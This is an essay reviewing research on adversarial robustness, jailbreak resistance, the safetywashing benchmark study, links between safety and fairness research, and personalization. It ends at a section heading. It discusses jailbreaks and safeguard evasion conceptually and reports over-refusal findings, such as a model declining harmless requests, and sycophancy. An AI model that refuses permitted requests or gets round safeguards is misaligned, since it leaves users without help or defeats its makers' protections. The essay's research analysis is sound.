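In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a good classifier labelled correctly, changed the pixels very slightly and got different labels. People usually couldn't see a difference between the original and altered pictures. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this early work had no security purpose. It showed that neural networks don't process pictures as people do. According to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), more than 18,000 works cite the 2013 paper.

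Researchers soon settled on a standard problem. An attacker receives a photograph *x* with the correct label *y* and may add a change *δ* of limited size. The attack succeeds if the classifier *f* then gives a wrong label:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, where ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

A common limit *ε* lets the attacker alter each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Ian Goodfellow and others meant defending against such changes as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, concluded that this hadn't happened. The best defences came from training directly on the toy problem, and they seemed not to withstand other kinds of change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that progress on the toy problem has also stalled, judging by the public leaderboard RobustBench.

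In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covered robustness only to unfamiliar conditions and treated security as a separate class of problem. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) combined the two in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They made robustness the first of four problems, followed by monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. Their robustness agenda covered both deliberate attacks and rare events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down.

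"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines machine-learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare but extreme ones. This differs from both the broad and the narrow definition. The paper also calls for robustness research to look beyond tiny changes to images, because someone trying to get a picture past a copyright detector can rotate it, and malware doesn't have to look like harmless software.

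### Talking a chatbot out of its safeguards

Many robustness researchers then moved from image classifiers to language models, where they studied whether a user could get a chatbot to do something its makers had trained it to refuse. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

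Limiting how much an attacker could change a photograph made sense, because a large enough change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, also changes the correct answer. But a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, however a user words the request, so there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.

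In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add that in some tests, differences in policy are counted as weak safeguards. For example, a model may lose points for reproducing copyrighted text even though its makers never tried to prevent that.

The main argument for counting robustness research as safety research is that safeguards need to work even when people try to defeat them. If a determined user can get round a chatbot's refusals, the refusals restrict only people who don't try very hard. Rando and colleagues think developers may have reduced typical failures but have barely improved resistance to the strongest attacks. Rare failures also matter more as models become more capable.

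Another argument, listed in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), comes from alignment. Future developers may guide an AI agent with a second model that scores its actions according to human values. The agent could then drift towards actions that the second model scores too highly, so the second model has to be robust even without a human attacker. Ren and colleagues distrust verbal arguments like this one, both for and against robustness, and prefer to measure what the tests capture.

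### Threats that nobody faces

Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defending against small changes. Many presented their work as security research, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing real case in which an attacker would need the change to be imperceptible. The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker could knock the sign over instead, and a self-driving car has to cope with fallen and missing signs anyway.

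They also described an "attack" in which the attacker shows the classifier ordinary, unaltered photographs until it gets one wrong. If a defence against tiny changes raises the error rate on ordinary photographs from 5% to 13%, an attacker choosing photographs at random would need about 8 attempts on average instead of 20. Many published defences did increase ordinary errors, so against this attacker they were worse than no defence.

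Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. An attacker can exploit even a rare error if it is easy to find and repeat, so the ordinary error rate isn't enough to judge a defence. He thought researchers should estimate how often an attacker would be present. In one comparison, a defended classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

For older systems, later evidence mostly supports the critics. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and describes cases where nobody had a clear motive, or where ordinary security measures would largely have dealt with the problem. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, couldn't identify a real attacker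 who used the gradient calculations common in research. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited this finding for systems that detect network intruders. But successful intruders have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that there are none.

The objection is much weaker against research on jailbreaks, because people plainly do try to jailbreak models. Ren and colleagues tested models with 1,405 jailbreak templates that people had written outside research settings.

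Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for studying attacks: to find weaknesses in real systems and to understand machine learning better. They want authors to say which applies. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, well-defined problems like the one Gilmer and colleagues criticized. A paper on imperceptible changes can therefore be good science without making anyone safer, and it would be misleading only if presented as protection against a real threat.

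### Does a safety test measure more than capability?

Some robustness research also makes models better at their ordinary tasks. A self-driving car that handles snow well is safer, but it is also a better product, so its maker would want that improvement anyway. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general capability improvements as progress on safety. To find out which safety tests allow this, they compared each test's results with a general capability score.

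They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test's results to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ*, between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety test. *ρ* is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

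The calculation is easier to follow with five imaginary models and only two capability tests.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 1.5 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 1.0 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 50 | −1.0 | 50 | 90 |
| E | 40 | 40 | −2.0 | 30 | 60 |

Maths and knowledge both have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1. With two positively correlated tests, principal component analysis gives each a weight of 1/√2. Model A is 20 points above the mean in maths and 10 above it in knowledge, so its capability score is

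(20/√200 + 10/√200) / √2 = 1.5.

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The quiz ranks the models almost exactly as capability does, with only A and B swapped, so Σ*d*² = 2 and *ρ* = 0.9. In resisting attacks, the models rank 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3, which gives Σ*d*² = 26 and *ρ* = −0.3. A company could probably raise its quiz score just by building a more capable model, but this wouldn't be a promising way to resist attacks.

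The table below gives the real correlations, which Ren and colleagues reported as percentages. The two rows about photographs are for image classifiers, and the rest are for chat models.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing naturally difficult photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Understanding long passages, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
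| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, with examples chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Coping with altered wording | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
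| Resisting jailbreaks | Three tests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Resisting tiny changes to pixels | Gradient attacks on ImageNet | −41.8% |
| Not echoing the user's views | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For photographs and calibration, the comparison is with ordinary accuracy instead of the twelve-test score. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

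Robustness tests fall on both sides of this line. Ren and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A and ANLI may once have measured a separate weakness, but better models now do well on them without special work on robustness. Resistance to jailbreaks and to tiny pixel changes hasn't improved in the same way. By this measure, a robustness problem can stop being a useful target for safety research as models improve, even if failures still hurt people.

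### Objections and follow-ups

A high correlation suggests that developers will probably improve a property anyway, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on something else, even if the property is important. They acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

Comparing different models is also a poor way to learn what a technique does to one model. A method that made a particular model more truthful without making it more capable could be progress, even though more capable models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues answer that researchers often ignore rules such as holding the model constant, and that a popular test should be hard to misuse.

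WMDP scores have a strong negative correlation with capability because Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers about weapons as safer. A company therefore can't present greater capability as progress on WMDP, but the test isn't independent of capability.

The correlation also depends on which models are tested. For the jailbreak templates, it was −31.4% among chat models but −79.2% among base models, which haven't been further trained to work as chatbots. Weak base models may have "resisted" partly because they couldn't produce a useful answer. Eight of the 26 chat models also belonged to one family, Qwen-1.5, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests.

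*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. The correlation between two safety tests for AI agents was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across eighteen. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the same eighteen models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The closest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and allows for similarities within model families. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more closely with capability than with scores on other benchmarks for the same safety concept, which broadly supports Ren and colleagues. Refusal was an exception, because models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more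 often.

Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method often mattered more than the subject. One multiple-choice test of refusal gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with written answers. They warn that safety concepts may have several independent parts, so weak agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is bad.

Two other results bear on whether safety is separate from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general language ability and a model's tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data for nine tests that it treats as "safetywashing-proof", and finds that many of them are largely unrelated to one another. The three jailbreak tests agree closely. They may measure a real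 common property, but all three used the same collection of harmful requests, HarmBench, which may explain some of the agreement.

### A certificate and a test of safeguards

The different tests for what counts as safety can give different answers for the same paper. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, examine certificates, which guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer. Exact methods of certification need so much computing that they suit mainly small networks. A more flexible method adds random noise to a photograph many times and counts the answers. If the leading answer has a probability of at least *p*₁ and the runner-up at most *p*₂, the certified distance is

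*r* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where *σ* is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, *r* is about 0.64. Smaller changes will, with high confidence, leave the answer the same, but the answer may have been wrong from the start. A railway camera that labelled every photograph "track clear" would earn a certificate for every photograph.

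Cullen and colleagues' paper meets the broad definition of safety because it aims to stop people from trusting guarantees that don't protect them. It doesn't meet the narrow one because the classifiers it mainly discusses are not highly capable systems. Cullen and colleagues call their subject security and show no sign of relabelling it as safety. They use "alignment issue" to mean a mismatch between the protection certificates are supposed to provide and the protection they do provide, so a keyword search could easily misfile the paper.

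Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using interfaces run by those companies or by other providers. One of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. The paper studies misuse of a capable system by a plausible attacker, so it fits both the narrow and the broad definitions.

The scores are less clearly about safety. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but the second-worst result on a difficult science test, so it may have seemed safe partly because it was incompetent. On another benchmark, R-Judge, a program that labelled every record of an agent's actions "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

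## Has fairness research been reframed as safety?

Only a small part of fairness research is now called safety research. Catalogues of safety datasets for language models now include tests for stereotypes, and in 2025 an international report on AI safety listed bias among the risks. But most fairness researchers still publish their work as fairness research, and they publish more than they did in 2020. Under the broad definition, their work was always safety research, but it has been reframed only if they have begun to call it safety or to do it alongside safety researchers.

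### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked for collaboration between the two fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then searched the titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The search returned 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant, so they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers.

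Each paper's label also depended on the keywords it matched. Papers that matched only safety keywords were labelled safety, those that matched only ethics keywords were labelled ethics, and those that matched both were labelled mixed. Only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then linked people who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the tendency to work with one's own kind:

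*h* = links within a group / all links.

Suppose that four safety researchers have five links among themselves, and three ethics researchers have all worked with one another, which adds three links. One of the ethics researchers, Gita, has also written a paper with two of the safety researchers, which adds two more. Eight of the ten links are within a group, so *h* is 80%. For the safety researchers alone it is 5 out of 7, or 71%, and for the ethics researchers 3 out of 5, or 60%. Both figures are lower than the overall one because Gita's two links to safety researchers are included in each group's total, but only once in the overall total.

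The real network contained the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

These figures depend on how one treats people like Gita, who has published in both fields. Putting her in a separate mixed group leaves only six of the ten links within a group and lowers *h* to 60%. Leaving her out raises *h* to 100%. In the real network, 51% of the authors had published in both fields.

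Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but this can't be right. Everyone on a joint paper gets the same score for it, so someone with only safety papers can never have a link to someone with only ethics papers, and homophily among such people would be 100%. The three percentages also fit together exactly if there are only two groups. The calculation therefore seems to assign each author with mixed work to one field or the other, so the result describes people who lean towards a field rather than people who work only in it.

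The separation is still real. Random links between two such groups would give a homophily of about one half. But the same papers create both the links and the labels, which inflates the measured figure. Two colleagues who write a pair of safety papers together will have the same label whatever they think of ethics research. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels or rewiring the links at random. Both checks break the connection between links and labels, so they underestimate the homophily expected by chance. Measuring the homophily between two other specialities, such as interpretability and reinforcement learning, would show whether this gap is unusual.

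Roytburg and Miller report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. In their detailed results, the figure is for authors instead, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network however its members are labelled, so the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

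Distances in the network are similarly ambiguous. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the figure was 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers and 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers. Ethics researchers were thus slightly less likely to be close to one another than to a safety researcher, which suggests a scattered field as much as an isolated one.

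Another problem is that the keywords can misclassify papers. "Hate speech", "stereotyping" and "gender bias" are on the ethics list, while "red teaming", "jailbreaking" and "guardrails" are on the safety list. A paper on whether a chatbot produces hate speech could therefore count as ethics even if its authors considered it safety research. Adding "red teaming" to the abstract would make it count as mixed, even if the experiment and the team stayed the same. The 609 mixed papers may include real collaborations, relabelled fairness research, and papers that merely contain a word from the other list.

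*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls the division into two camps a false binary. The large number of authors classed as mixed partly supports this, although one stray keyword is enough to class an author as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers, so their network can't show whether the fields were moving closer together. To look for a trend, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Safety papers had become more like the average ethics paper over the years. They warn that AI writing tools may recently have made all papers sound more alike, and the spread of language models as a subject could have had the same effect.

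One of them also sorted all 3,550 papers by hand. The safety papers lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias, and included almost no studies that involved affected people in a system's design. Recent ethics papers had begun to cover jailbreaks and data poisoning. On this evidence, some ethics researchers have taken up safety topics, but safety researchers have shown little interest in fairness methods.

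### What the abstracts mention

Silva and Oduro compared what the two fields write about, using the 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers from their count. They recorded whether each abstract mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, counting even a single sentence. About 11% of safety abstracts did, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. They also recorded whether the abstract described the harm in the vocabulary of safety, ethics, both or neither, and how it treated race.

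Some of these results follow from the way they defined the two classes.

| Finding | How far the definitions explain it |
|---|---|
| 77.8% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people | Almost entirely, because such harm defines the ethics class |
| 11.3% of safety abstracts do | Partly, because catastrophic risk and generic "harmful content" don't count |
| 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race | Partly, because most papers on social bias in language models go to ethics |
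| 8.8% of safety papers use ethics vocabulary | Partly, for the same reason |
| 3 of 254 race-focused papers describe the racial harm in safety terms | Much less, because the 254 come from both classes |
| 55% of race-focused papers appear at three ethics conferences | Very little, because authors choose where to submit |

An abstract about stopping a model from helping to make a biological weapon doesn't count toward the 11% if it mentions only catastrophic risk, though such a weapon would plainly harm people. The contrast between 11% and 78% is therefore better evidence of how researchers describe their work than of how much each field cares about human welfare. The most common harm terms in safety abstracts include "harmful", "attacks" and "jailbreak", while those in ethics abstracts include "bias", "unfair" and "groups".

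The figure also varies by subject. Harm to people appears in 2% of abstracts on interpretability, 22% of those on red-teaming and 46% of those on auditing. The overall figure barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. A large influx of fairness researchers might have raised it more, although under the class definitions many of their papers would have counted as ethics rather than safety.

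The best evidence against reframing comes from race-focused papers about language models and other generative systems. Silva and Oduro found about 79 of these, of which 76 described the racial harm in the language of ethics. The yearly number rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025. The papers were about the systems that safety researchers study, so they could easily have used the safety label, but almost none did. The count is approximate because it relies on keywords, but errors of a few papers wouldn't change the pattern.

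Race-focused research did not disappear either. It grew from 17 ethics papers in 2020 to 69 in 2025 and stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research. Ethics as a whole stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of accepted papers, while safety papers came to outnumber ethics papers.

Silva and Oduro interpret these results through the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. On this view, the scope of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. Silva and Oduro derived three expectations from the theory and said which results would contradict each one. For example, one expectation would have failed if race-focused research had risen alongside safety research at the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences. That didn't happen, and the other two expectations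 also held.

The results fit the theory, but they also fit a more ordinary explanation. Researchers on racial harm already had their own conferences, colleagues and vocabulary before safety research took off, and may have seen no reason to leave. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They didn't measure severity, so this conclusion comes from the theory rather than the data.

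### How a stereotype test became a safety test

The evidence that fairness research has been reframed as safety is much stronger for datasets that test language models. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 public datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of these models. Of the 25 published from 2018 to 2021, 14 measured social bias, and 13 of those covered gender.

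Many of the datasets' creators had not called their work safety. Röttger and colleagues chose a "wide and open definition" of safety, and avoided relying on a keyword search partly because it would miss relevant datasets that never mention the word. They therefore labelled some older bias tests as safety work retroactively.

Research on measuring stereotypes shows how this happened. In 2016 and 2017, researchers found social biases in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. In mid-2018, two teams published tests of gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The engineer phoned the cleaner because she needed the keys," a biased system might link "she" to the cleaner because of stereotypes about the two jobs.

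Fluent language models needed a different kind of test, so researchers gave them the beginning of a sentence and examined how they finished it. BOLD, a 2021 dataset, worked this way. HolisticBias, from 2022, combined 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce some 460,000 test cases. By 2023, DiscrimEval was testing whether a model's decisions changed depending on who they were about. Röttger and colleagues list it under bias in a catalogue of safety datasets, and Ren and colleagues also treated it as a safety benchmark.

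Researchers kept asking much the same question, whether a system treats people differently because of the group they belong to. The models and the format of the tests changed, so this was more than relabelling, but some of the technique stayed the same. About half of the 33 bias datasets in the review use templates, and researchers later used templates to test language-model safety more broadly.

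Meanwhile, researchers working on conversational software had begun to use the term "safety" for their own work. Röttger and colleagues trace this to at least 2019, when two teams published datasets for evaluating and improving the safety of dialogue agents. In 2022, companies including Anthropic and Meta released datasets that covered many kinds of harm, and these made broad safety testing a prominent theme.

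Bias then became a smaller part of a much larger collection. It was the main subject of 56% of the datasets published up to 2021 but 16% (19 of 119) of those from 2022 to 2024. Some of the broader datasets may also test for bias, so the decline is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Bias testing came early for language models, and much of what people now call language-model safety developed around it.

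Research on toxic language has been more divided between safety and ethics. Developers train models to avoid such language and build classifiers to detect it, and both are standard safety measures. Silva and Oduro point to studies from 2020 to 2025 which found that these measures could harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter might mistake ordinary dialect for abuse. The researchers described and published these findings as ethics, even though they concerned safety measures.

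### Bias enters an official list, then leaves

Governments and companies also decide what counts as safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts helped write, put bias under "risks from malfunctions", between unreliability and loss of control. It warned that general-purpose AI can amplify social and political biases and lead to discrimination. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the system safety tradition, noted the report's broad scope but objected that reliability and safety are different.

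This 2025 edition gave more space to other dangers, but it treated bias as a safety risk in its own right. Roytburg and Miller cite it as an example of a safety report that largely neglects bias and fairness, a criticism that fits the next edition better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The new edition leaves such broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel, but it still covers jobs and human autonomy as well as catastrophic risks. Britain's AI Security Institute had already stopped working on bias in 2025.

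AI companies mostly left discrimination out of their frontier safety frameworks, which set out what level of danger would make them act. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

### Absorbed, bypassed or left alone?

What happened to fairness research depends on the kind of research and where one looks. Silva and Oduro counted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination. About half (883) dealt with how systems allocate things such as loans or jobs, and another 205 were about systems that work less well for some groups. Conference programmes give little sign that safety researchers have absorbed the work on allocation.

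The remaining 690 papers, on social bias and harmful portrayals of groups, are the most likely to be called safety. Adding all of them to the narrow count would raise it by about a third, from 2,182 papers to 2,872. That would be a generous estimate of how much research could be reclassified as safety, since many of the authors describe their work as ethics and would presumably object.

Fairness research also kept growing. It stayed near 40% of ethics research, which implies roughly 130 papers in 2020 and 490 in 2025, so researchers have mostly kept publishing this work as fairness research. Governments and companies have largely left fairness out of the frontier frameworks and the latest international report.

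Many on the ethics side think they lose more than a label because of this. According to what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, attention to unlikely but extreme dangers takes money, talent and public concern away from people AI already harms. On this view, justice for those people has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks. Silva and Oduro similarly argue that safety has overshadowed ethics and drawn political attention away from present harms.

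Some safety researchers, including David Krueger, complain of dilution. Roytburg and Miller also describe a "scoping argument", common among engineers, that demands for justice or inclusivity can be too vague to build into a system. That is a reason to doubt that fairness research could simply be merged into technical safety work, though much fairness research consists of precise measurements.

Both complaints tend to assume that the fields compete for a fixed amount of attention and resources. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) attributes the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings, and argues that the two sides would do better to join forces against people who want to accelerate AI. The publication figures offer some support for this view, because ethics kept its overall share of papers while safety grew. But the share of ethics papers fell at the machine-learning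 and language conferences, and paper counts don't show who received grants or influenced legislation.

A wider definition of safety wouldn't necessarily satisfy the critics either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that members of one community can cite the other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing their own methods or priorities. Silva and Oduro, who want safety to include anti-Black harm, caution that readers might take their results as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

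## When is personalization research safety research?

Personalization researchers usually want a system to treat people differently, which is what fairness researchers worry about. Under the broad definition, personalization work is safety research only if the researchers personalize a model to prevent harm or study the harm that personalization can cause.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot has information about each patient. Its developers might use this information to suit a patient's tastes, for example by making the chatbot give short answers without jargon. They might also use it for user-specific safety, so that the chatbot explains fasting to most patients but not to one with an eating disorder. Other researchers might study harms of personalization, such as flattery, manipulation, emotional reliance and loss of privacy.

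Researchers describe all three kinds of work in much the same words. They use "aligned" both for a model that suits someone's tastes and for one that avoids hurting them. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) use "robust" in a special sense, to describe a model whose answers are both accurate and suited to the user's preferences.

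### One score for everyone

Researchers were personalizing language software long before they called the work alignment. In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 124 with a form of "personalize" in the title, on subjects such as recipes, translation and news.

The connection with alignment came from the way companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from a reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual reward model gives each answer *a* a single score *u*(*a*), and assumes that people prefer it to answer *b* with probability

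e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

The score depends on the answer but not on who is judging it, so the model treats disagreement between people as noise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and 20% from low-income ones. The chatbot can offer essay-writing tips or information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The table uses invented values for how much each answer helps.

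| What the chatbot offers | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips to everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Grant information to everyone | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Whichever answer helps the user more | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |

When users compare the two answers, 80% choose the essay tips. The reward model therefore scores the tips higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the chatbot learns to offer them to everyone. Grant information would do more good on average, but the comparisons don't record how much each answer matters to people. Personalization gives the best result if the chatbot knows or can guess each family's income.

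Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. This can reward people for lying. Suppose that 60% of users rank essay tips first, grants second and campus tours last, while the other 40% swap the first two. Essay tips win 80% of their comparisons and grants win 70%. If the minority pretend to like essay tips least, the tips' average falls to 60% and grants, still at 70%, rank first.

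The researchers' own remedy was to predict a range of scores for each answer, which shows where raters disagree. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Many jailbreaks exploit conflicts between these two aims. When the researchers penalized answers with widely varying scores, their model gave jailbroken answers the higher score much less often. This research on disagreement produced a defence against misuse, which even the narrow definition covers.

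### Pluralistic alignment and its limits

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three ways for a model to reflect people's differing values. The question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" can illustrate them:

- An **Overton pluralistic** model sets out all the reasonable answers.
- A **steerable** model answers from a chosen perspective, such as that of a particular religion.
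- A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as a given population would. If 30% of the population thinks eating meat is wrong, so does the model in 30% of its answers.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as steerable pluralism, with the model steered towards one user's values. Other researchers have worked on presenting several views at once. An earlier method did this by combining the output of several models, each representing a community, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views.

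AAAI's alignment track now lists pluralistic alignment among its topics, but a more pluralistic model isn't necessarily safer. A distributional model, for example, would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues treat safety as a possible restriction on which answers count as reasonable, not as the purpose of pluralism.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, consider what those limits should be. They object to a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which feedback from typically fewer than 100 people shapes a model that hundreds of millions use. Personalization would give users more say, but its benefits and risks are hard to separate, because people may come to depend on a more useful chatbot and may tell a more sympathetic one things they would otherwise keep private.

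One proposal divides control over personalization into three tiers. Laws would forbid some uses, such as personalizing a model to incite genocide. Companies would set further limits within the law, for instance on political jokes, and users could then adjust the model within both sets of limits.

This arrangement deals better with users who want to harm others than with models that harm their own users. Flattery, for example, can harm users, but it is legal and many people enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that users might freely control what a chatbot remembers, because this creates few risks to others. Later experiments suggest it can create risks for the users themselves.

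### The same question from a different person

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of requests that are harmless from most people but risky from some. Most people who ask how long someone can go without food are merely curious, but the answer could make an eating disorder worse. Advice on starting a fire quickly is useful to a camper but dangerous to give to an arsonist.

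The benchmark, U-SafeBench, has 157 user profiles, based mainly on medical conditions and criminal records. Each of its 1,936 test cases pairs a profile with a request. A model should refuse in 1,507 cases and help in the other 429, where the user is, for example, a healthy adult with no criminal record. In and colleagues gave 18 models both the profile and the request, then had another language model judge whether each had refused.

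On average, the models refused only 18.6% of the risky requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%, but it helped with only 69.5% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o mini helped with 91.8% of the harmless requests and refused 7.4% of the risky ones. Three of the 18 models were Llama Guard classifiers, which developers use to detect harmful content rather than to answer questions. Leaving them out raises the average refusal rate to 21.3%. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

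The scoring also counts only refusal as safe, so a chatbot could fail even if it answered the question about food carefully and told the user where to get help. Refusing can be unfair, too. In another of the benchmark's examples, the safe choice is not to help a depressed person buy ingredients for a margarita, which a fairness researcher might call discrimination on medical grounds.

*PSG-Agent* (2025) extends user-specific safety to AI agents by estimating how risky each action is for the particular user. This could prevent more harm because agents can place orders as well as discuss them, but it also gives companies more reason to keep sensitive information about people.

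### Flattery from a chatbot that knows its user

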